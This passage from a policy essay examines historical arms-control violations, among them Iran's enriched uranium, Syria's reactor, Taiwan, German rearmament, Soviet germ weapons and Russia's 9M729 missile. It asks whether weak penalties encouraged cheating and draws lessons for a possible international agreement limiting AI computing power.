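That is encouraging, but the agency can see much less than it could before the attacks. According to Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*, it estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025. This contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA says a state might need to make a bomb. On 18 November 2026, Grossi said that the agency could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it. Inspectors had access only to the power station at Bushehr, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026).

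Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says inspectors may not visit the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. He suspects the request is a way of finding out how well American weapons worked. The United States has offered $20 million for information about the programme, but Grossi says inspectors would provide better information. As of early December, Iran was still a member of the NPT, although some Iranians were calling for it to leave.

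### Syria's reactor

Syria, an NPT member, began building a reactor in its eastern desert in 2001 with North Korean help. It probably wanted to counter Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had defeated it repeatedly. Syria could expect some protection from Russia in the Security Council, but it knew that Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, so it presumably relied on secrecy.

Israeli intelligence, not the IAEA, discovered Syria's reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria cleared away the wreckage, put up a new building on the site and allowed inspectors one visit in 2008. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and its Board referred Syria to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty.

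Syria apparently never tried to rebuild the reactor. In September 2025, the IAEA reported that samples from a possibly related site contained particles of processed uranium, and the government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's agreed to cooperate with the agency's inquiries.

The treaty's own system failed both to detect and to punish the cheating, so the case cannot show which failure mattered more to Syria. It is good evidence that deterrence by denial can work if a rival finds the site early. The example is less reassuring for a compute agreement, because a reactor takes years to build and cannot be moved, whereas a hidden computing cluster may be ready within months.

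### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea ran a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and abandoned it under American pressure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. It joined the NPT in 1975. Scientists at its atomic research institute later extracted a little plutonium and used lasers to enrich uranium, without reporting either to the IAEA. The laser equipment was originally meant to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal used in reactors. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* puts the enriched uranium at 0.2 grams, enriched to an average of 10%.

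There is little sign that the government wanted a bomb by then. The research institute did not tell the responsible ministry about the enrichment until June 2004. The Nautilus Institute thinks the research institute expected the tiny quantity to go unnoticed. The scientists may therefore have given little thought to what would happen if anyone found out.

South Korea's Additional Protocol, which came into force in February 2004, strengthened inspections and required a much fuller declaration. South Korea disclosed the experiments that August in connection with its first declaration under the protocol, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The agency's Board expressed "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and welcomed the corrective action (IAEA, 2004). It did not refer South Korea to the Security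 Council, and nobody imposed sanctions. In 2008 the agency concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Weak penalties do not always encourage cheating. This leniency did not lead to more of it, probably because the motive was weak and the new inspections made repetition risky. South Korea also depended on American protection, so it had a great deal to lose even though the IAEA imposed no penalty.

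Leniency towards one violator can anger another. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the agency treated Iran far more harshly than South Korea for similar conduct reported in the same month. South Korea used 3.5 kg of natural uranium in its secret enrichment experiments, and Iran used 8 kg. The experiments were comparable, but Iran was also building an enrichment plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges.

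The difference in treatment may be part of a pattern. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow (2015) found that states seeking nuclear weapons were less likely to face sanctions or attack if they had joined more nonproliferation agreements. Governments seem to regard these states as less dangerous and easier to persuade. Such leniency is sensible if membership reveals a state's intentions, but it also gives a state that plans to cheat a reason to join more agreements.

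### Taiwan's programme

China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave Taiwan a strong motive to seek nuclear weapons, and America's growing friendship with Beijing in the 1970s made it stronger. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 while working towards the ability to produce plutonium. Bell et al. (2023) list Taiwan, West Germany, South Korea and Sweden among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up their nuclear programmes.

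Miller's thesis argues that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the country making the threat and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan fits both conditions. It relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and it had started its programme before Congress passed the sanctions laws. Macdonald suggests other reasons Taiwan might have continued despite American warnings. It may have expected the United States to abandon it anyway, or thought it could hide its progress.

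American intelligence agencies and IAEA inspectors became suspicious. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, and the following year the United States demanded changes to Taiwan's research programme. But Taiwan apparently tried again in the 1980s. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor permanently.

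Taiwan is the clearest case of a threatened penalty stopping nuclear weapons work, although Taiwan resumed the work after the first attempt to stop it. In the 1970s the United States mainly required Taiwan to stop, and Taiwan kept most of what it valued in the relationship. Iklé had warned that a violator who only has to restore the previous situation has little reason not to try again. The United States succeeded a second time, but it also needed an informant, without whom it might have noticed the renewed work too late.

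### How long the penalties took

The table shows how the violations came to light and how long UN sanctions took. The entries in the last column are judgements, and several were hard to decide.

| Case | How the violation came to light | UN sanctions over the programme | What explains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 | Immediate, using an embargo already in place | Poor detection |
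| North Korea | IAEA analysis in 1992 | After 14 years | Strong motive, helped by a weak penalty |
| Iran before 2002 | Exiles in 2002 | After four years | Poor detection |
| Iran since 2018 | IAEA reports from 2019 | After six years | Punishment despite compliance |
| Syria | Israeli intelligence, made public by the 2007 strike | Never | Poor detection by inspectors |
| South Korea | Its own declaration in 2004 | None | Poor detection |
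| Taiwan | US intelligence and IAEA inspections in the 1970s | None, but US pressure followed quickly | Strong motive and an underestimated penalty |

Poor detection is the most common factor in these cases, but penalties can still matter. If inspectors have only a 10% chance of catching a violation, the loss from being caught must be more than nine times the gain from getting away with it to deter cheating, even if every detected violation is punished. Iraq and Syria may both have thought they were unlikely to be caught, so a somewhat heavier penalty would probably have made little difference to them.

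North Korea is the strongest evidence that weak penalties encourage cheating, but the penalty was weak partly because North Korea could retaliate, and it already had the bomb when sanctions were strengthened after 2006. Taiwan also supports the claim, since it stopped its weapons work once the United States, on which it depended, made a credible threat. Neither case shows precisely how much the penalty mattered, because we can't observe the same country with the same motive facing a different penalty.

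### When punishment drives a state away

Severe punishment can also make cheating harder to detect. In November 2025, Grossi told the IAEA's Board that inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the facilities that the June attacks had spared (IAEA, 2025). The Board then passed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate fully and account for its enriched uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by canceling an agreement on how inspections would resume at the damaged sites.

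The Board passed another resolution in June 2026. Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution* apparently describes the same one, and reports that it passed by 21 votes to three, with Russia and China among those against. In September, Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" while it was under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Inspectors could not work safely at a site that might be bombed, though the argument is also convenient for a state with something to hide.

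Earlier cases suggest the same conclusion. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 when the IAEA pressed for access, before anyone had imposed a penalty. Some historians think Israel's attack on Osirak made Iraq more secretive about its nuclear programme and more determined to pursue it. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) cites research on preventive attacks and considers the unintended dangers of coercion as well as its chances of success.

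A heavier penalty therefore helps only if detection does not fall too far. In the earlier example, where cheating gains 10, raising the loss from 5 to 30 lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 67% to 25%. If the harsher penalty also led states to expel inspectors, and detection fell from 70% to 20%, the agreement would no longer deter cheating. If detection fell only to 50%, the harsher penalty would still strengthen deterrence.

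The objection is easy to overstate because of another selection effect. Other countries reserve their harshest measures for the states they consider most determined, and those states would probably hide their programmes anyway. Iraq was interested in nuclear weapons before Israel bombed Osirak, and Iran had hidden its enrichment for about 18 years before the UN punished it. The attacks on Iran also destroyed equipment, which may have delayed a bomb, but they made it harder to tell how close Iran was to one.

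Miller makes a related objection in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the American think tank CNAS. A threat deters a state only if it believes that complying will spare it punishment. Iraq gave up its programmes and remained under sanctions until the United States invaded. Libya gave up its own in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran was complying with the 2015 deal when the United States abandoned it.

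False accusations weaken deterrence. If cheating brings a gain of 10 and punishment a loss of 30, a state that expects no punishment when it complies will be deterred if detection is more than 25% likely. If the state expects a 50% chance of being punished even when it complies, detection must be more than 62.5% likely to deter it. If it is certain to be punished either way, no level of detection will deter it, and raising the penalty won't help because that makes complying worse by the same amount.

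## Whether weak penalties encouraged cheating on other arms treaties

In most of the nuclear cases, inspectors knew too little for a heavier penalty to matter. Between the world wars, by contrast, Germany's former enemies knew a good deal about its cheating and had troops in the country until 1930, but they left most of the violations unpunished.

### German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty

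The Versailles Treaty, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Allied officers inspected barracks and factories until early 1927. They supervised the destruction of large quantities of arms, but also found hidden weapons, unauthorised reserves and a general staff working under another name.

For a few years Germany had good reason to fear punishment. At a conference in Spa in July 1920, the Allies threatened to occupy more German territory if Germany missed its disarmament deadlines. They occupied three Rhineland towns in 1921, mainly over war reparations, and in January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the industrial Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on timber and coal deliveries. The German army did shrink to about its legal size in these years. But the Ruhr occupation also halted most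 inspections for over a year. It damaged France's finances and annoyed Britain, and no French government was keen to repeat it.

The next penalty was much milder. After a general inspection in the winter of 1924–25 found many violations, the Allies delayed their departure from the Cologne area by about a year, then left before Germany had corrected all of them. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. The German government fell, but the Allies imposed no penalty and withdrew their inspectors within weeks. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that German and Soviet units trained with chemical weapons at one of the Soviet sites, Tomka, near the Volga. Allied inspectors had no right to inspect it. A compute treaty would have the same gap if a member could train its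 models in a non-member's data centres.

Adolf Hitler expected rearmament to be risky. Days after becoming chancellor in 1933, he told his generals that if France had real statesmen, it would attack before Germany was ready. He kept the new air force officially secret until March 1935, when he revealed it and announced conscription for an army of 36 divisions, or more than 500,000 men. Britain, France and Italy protested, and the League of Nations condemned the breach of the Treaty of Versailles. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of its own, far above the treaty's limit. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, and again no country responded with force.

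France could have imposed a stronger penalty in 1935, when its army could still have beaten Germany's. But that would have meant a war that few French voters wanted, to enforce a treaty that many people in Britain thought unfair. Such a penalty would probably have worked better on the German governments of the 1920s, which wanted foreign loans and the departure of foreign troops, than on Hitler, who wanted conquest. But Hitler moved in steps, and each unpunished step gave him less reason to fear punishment for the next. The German case is therefore strong evidence that weak enforcement encourages cheating, although the Allies had started with severe penalties and gradually stopped using them.

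### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspections (Cross, 2021). The convention sets no penalties. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

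The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, by Leitenberg's account. At least seven or eight of them were plants that together could produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to start. Because the decision came before the signing, the convention's lack of penalties cannot explain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons, but it may explain why it signed anyway. Members can withdraw on three months' notice, though Finke says none has. A state that expects no inspections can keep both its weapons and its reputation by staying.

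Zilinskas identifies six factors behind the decision. An older programme already existed, and a civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover. Leading scientists wanted money for genetic engineering and found that military arguments were the best way to get it. The armed forces wanted any technology the West might have, and planners thought germ weapons could give the Soviet Union an advantage after a nuclear war. The programme could also probably be kept secret. Only the last factor concerns the risk of being caught, and none concerns the penalty. Zilinskas reconstructed this list, since the documents remain classified and the scientists who talked to him lacked the clearance to know how the leadership decided.

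Fear of American cheating may also have contributed to the Soviet decision to cheat. In the late 1960s, US agencies fed Moscow false information suggesting that the United States had a secret germ weapons programme, and a double agent kept up the story after President Nixon had ended the real programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg, who with Zilinskas wrote the history it summarises, concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception had not affected the decision.

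The West could withhold things the Soviet Union needed. Zilinskas quotes Leonid Brezhnev telling the Politburo in 1971 that "we need their credits, their agriculture, and their technology". But Western governments could not threaten to cut these off over a programme they could not prove existed. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention and that Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. When it made the accusation, the United States was already restricting grain sales over the invasion of Afghanistan, so it had less left to threaten.

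Better evidence came in October 1989, 17 years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Even if only 1,000 people understood the programme's purpose at any one time, one such defector in 17 years is a rate of about 0.006% per person per year, some 85 times lower than the 0.5% used earlier for people who know about a hidden computing cluster. The comparison is rough, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad and most staff knew only their own part of the work, but it suggests that a closed state can keep a very large programme secret.

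Western governments did not punish the Soviet Union after obtaining proof of its biological weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that President Bush did not mention the programme when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta in December 1989. In January the Soviet defence minister opposed exchanging information with the Americans because it would contradict years of denials. The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions from then until July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme, without success. Western leaders needed Gorbachev's help with German reunification. He was losing control at home, and sanctions might have weakened him and strengthened the generals who ran the programme.

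Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and Russia promised to let Western experts into its military laboratories. Talks on those visits collapsed in 1996, and the three laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The United States and the European Union had more success with the programme's civilian and agricultural sites, where they gained access by paying for conversion to peaceful work. Paying may have worked better than protesting, but the civilian sites were also poorer and less secret to begin with.

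### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Inspectors could visit only agreed sites, and their visits ended in May 2001.

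Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a cruise missile forbidden by the INF Treaty, by the mid-2000s. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km, so each test looked lawful by itself. American intelligence noticed the testing in 2008 but needed years to establish that the missile was ground-launched, and the United States formally accused Russia only in July 2014. Russia began deploying the missile around December 2016.

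For more than three years after the accusation, the main response was diplomatic. In December 2017 the United States announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile and began research on one of its own. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

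Russia has always denied the violation. It said the missile could not reach 500 km and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. Evidence from Ukraine has since made the denial very hard to believe. Ukrainian prosecutors say a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 km, and experts identified the missile from photographs of debris from several strikes, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*.

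Russia could have left the treaty openly on six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States to build similar missiles immediately. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence believes that Moscow wanted to keep the Americans constrained while it quietly built its own force. When the treaty collapsed, Russia was in roughly the same position as if it had left openly, but with a head start of several years. Iklé had warned of an outcome very close to this.

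NATO had once made a heavier threat. In 1979 it decided to deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Deployment began in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to ban the whole category of missile. Repeating the threat after 2014 would presumably have worried Moscow more than sanctions on a few organisations, especially as Russia was already under sanctions over Crimea. But Russia had good reason to expect a mild response. Nearly three million Europeans had protested against the first deployment in October 1983, and in 2019 NATO said it had no intention of placing new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The US defence secretary, James Mattis, had also said that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, which made an expensive response harder to justify.

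A heavier penalty might not have kept Russia in compliance. Its officials had complained since 2007 that countries such as China, Iran and Pakistan could have these missiles while Russia could not. If Russia's main motive was concern about those countries' missiles, the threat of punishment might only have persuaded it to leave the treaty openly instead of cheating. Leaving openly would at least have given the United States and its allies earlier warning.

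### Syria after it joined the chemical convention

A sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people on 21 August 2013. The United States prepared to bomb Syrian government forces, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. The threat of force led a government at war to give up most of its chemical arsenal without the United States carrying out the strikes.

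Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. Its forces were dropping chlorine from helicopters by 2014, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later blamed the government for several attacks, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. The Security Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments, but this required another vote. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Later that year Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, which ended their power to assign blame and so protected Syria from detection as well as punishment.

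Some governments used force on their own initiative. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and a year later it struck three more sites with Britain and France after a chlorine attack in Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the second strikes. The strikes may have contributed, but the government had also just recaptured the suburbs around Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which probably mattered little to a government that had survived ten years of civil war.

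Bashar al-Assad probably expected limited punishment. The United States had called off planned strikes in 2013, and Russian forces had been based in Syria since 2015, so any larger attack on Syria risked a clash with Russia. He also chose chlorine, whose use is hard to punish because the convention allows countries to keep it as an industrial chemical and it disperses quickly, leaving little evidence. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors back, and they had more than 100 suspected sites to check. A government at risk of being overthrown might have kept some chemical weapons whatever the penalty, but the 2013 deal suggests that Assad's would give up a lot to avoid a penalty it believed was coming.

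### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outwards. This made it harder to use the radars to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, facing across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

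The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the unlawful site because a lawful one would have been in the far north, where construction was slower and more expensive. Soviet planners could not have expected to hide a building that size, so they must have thought the cover story would work or the consequences would be tolerable. For several years the United States did little more than protest. But it said it would not sign a new treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar, and by the late 1980s Gorbachev badly wanted that treaty. The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in 1987 and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a clear violation.

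Pasechnik defected that same month. The following August, Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons," according to talking points Hoffman found. Within ten months, the same minister in the same reforming government had admitted one violation and denied another, and the West had not imposed sanctions for either. The radar was unfinished, easy to photograph, of little use to the Soviet Union and an obstacle to a treaty it wanted. The germ weapons programme was hidden, valued by the army and much more shameful to admit. These differences may have mattered more to both decisions than heavier penalties would have.

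The United States later wanted to build the kind of missile defence that the same treaty banned, so it gave notice and left openly in 2002. Finke quotes President George W. Bush's explanation that the treaty prevented the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states. Russia objected but did little in response. A state that can leave without much penalty has less reason to cheat, although its departure may hurt the other parties as much as cheating would.

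### Destroying the declared chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and eight countries, including Syria, eventually declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors watched the destruction at each plant. Russia finished destroying its 40,000 tonnes in September 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its roughly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks.

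Both countries missed the final deadline of April 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The other members asked for progress reports and continued the inspections, but did not punish either country. This is the kind of violation that Chayes and Chayes thought typical, since both governments were trying to comply and destroying the weapons was slow, dangerous and expensive. Sanctions would hardly have sped up the work, but the money Western governments gave towards Russia's destruction plants probably did.

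Compliance was relatively easy because neither country had much use for the weapons, which were old and sometimes leaked, and both armies had better ways to destroy a target. By Downs and colleagues' definition, this part of the agreement was not very deep. It also covered only what governments had declared, so the inspectors correctly verified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile but could say little about what else it had. Six months after Russia finished, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Soviet-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian officials.

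### Six cases side by side

| Case | Monitoring | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Inspectors until 1927, then intelligence | Occupation in the early 1920s, later only protests | Partial disarmament, then open rearmament |
| Soviet germ weapons | None under the treaty | Private protests after a defection in 1989 | Programme continued for about 20 years after signing |
| Russia's 9M729 | Intelligence only after 2001 | Talks, limited sanctions, US withdrawal | Missile deployed, treaty ended |
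| Syria's chemical weapons | Inspectors and UN investigators | Vetoes in the Council, two rounds of air strikes | Declared stock removed, but attacks continued |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | US refusal to sign a new arms treaty | Admitted and dismantled |
| Declared chemical stockpiles | Inspectors at the plants | Patience and financial help | All destroyed by 2023, years late |

The case for heavier penalties rests mainly on Germany and Syria, which each behaved better when they had more reason to fear punishment. But other things also changed in both countries. Germany got a new leader with far larger ambitions, and Syria's war turned in the government's favour. In the last two cases, the penalties were also weak, but the countries eventually complied because they had little to gain from the weapons or wanted something else more.

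None of the six cases combines a strong motive to cheat with a severe penalty that the violator fully expected, the combination that would best test the claim. Such cases may exist, but the selection effect seen in the nuclear record would hide most of them. The six are also not independent. Moscow was a party in four and Syria's protector in a fifth, so they may reveal as much about Soviet and Russian governments as about treaties. A different choice of cases could give a different impression. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Finke notes that several parties broke at least its spirit before Japan gave notice to leave.

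There are too few cases to show statistically whether weak penalties encourage cheating. If weak penalties doubled the share of states that cheat from 10% to 20%, a researcher would need about 200 states under weak penalties and 200 under strong ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher would need that many even if states were assigned to the two groups at random.
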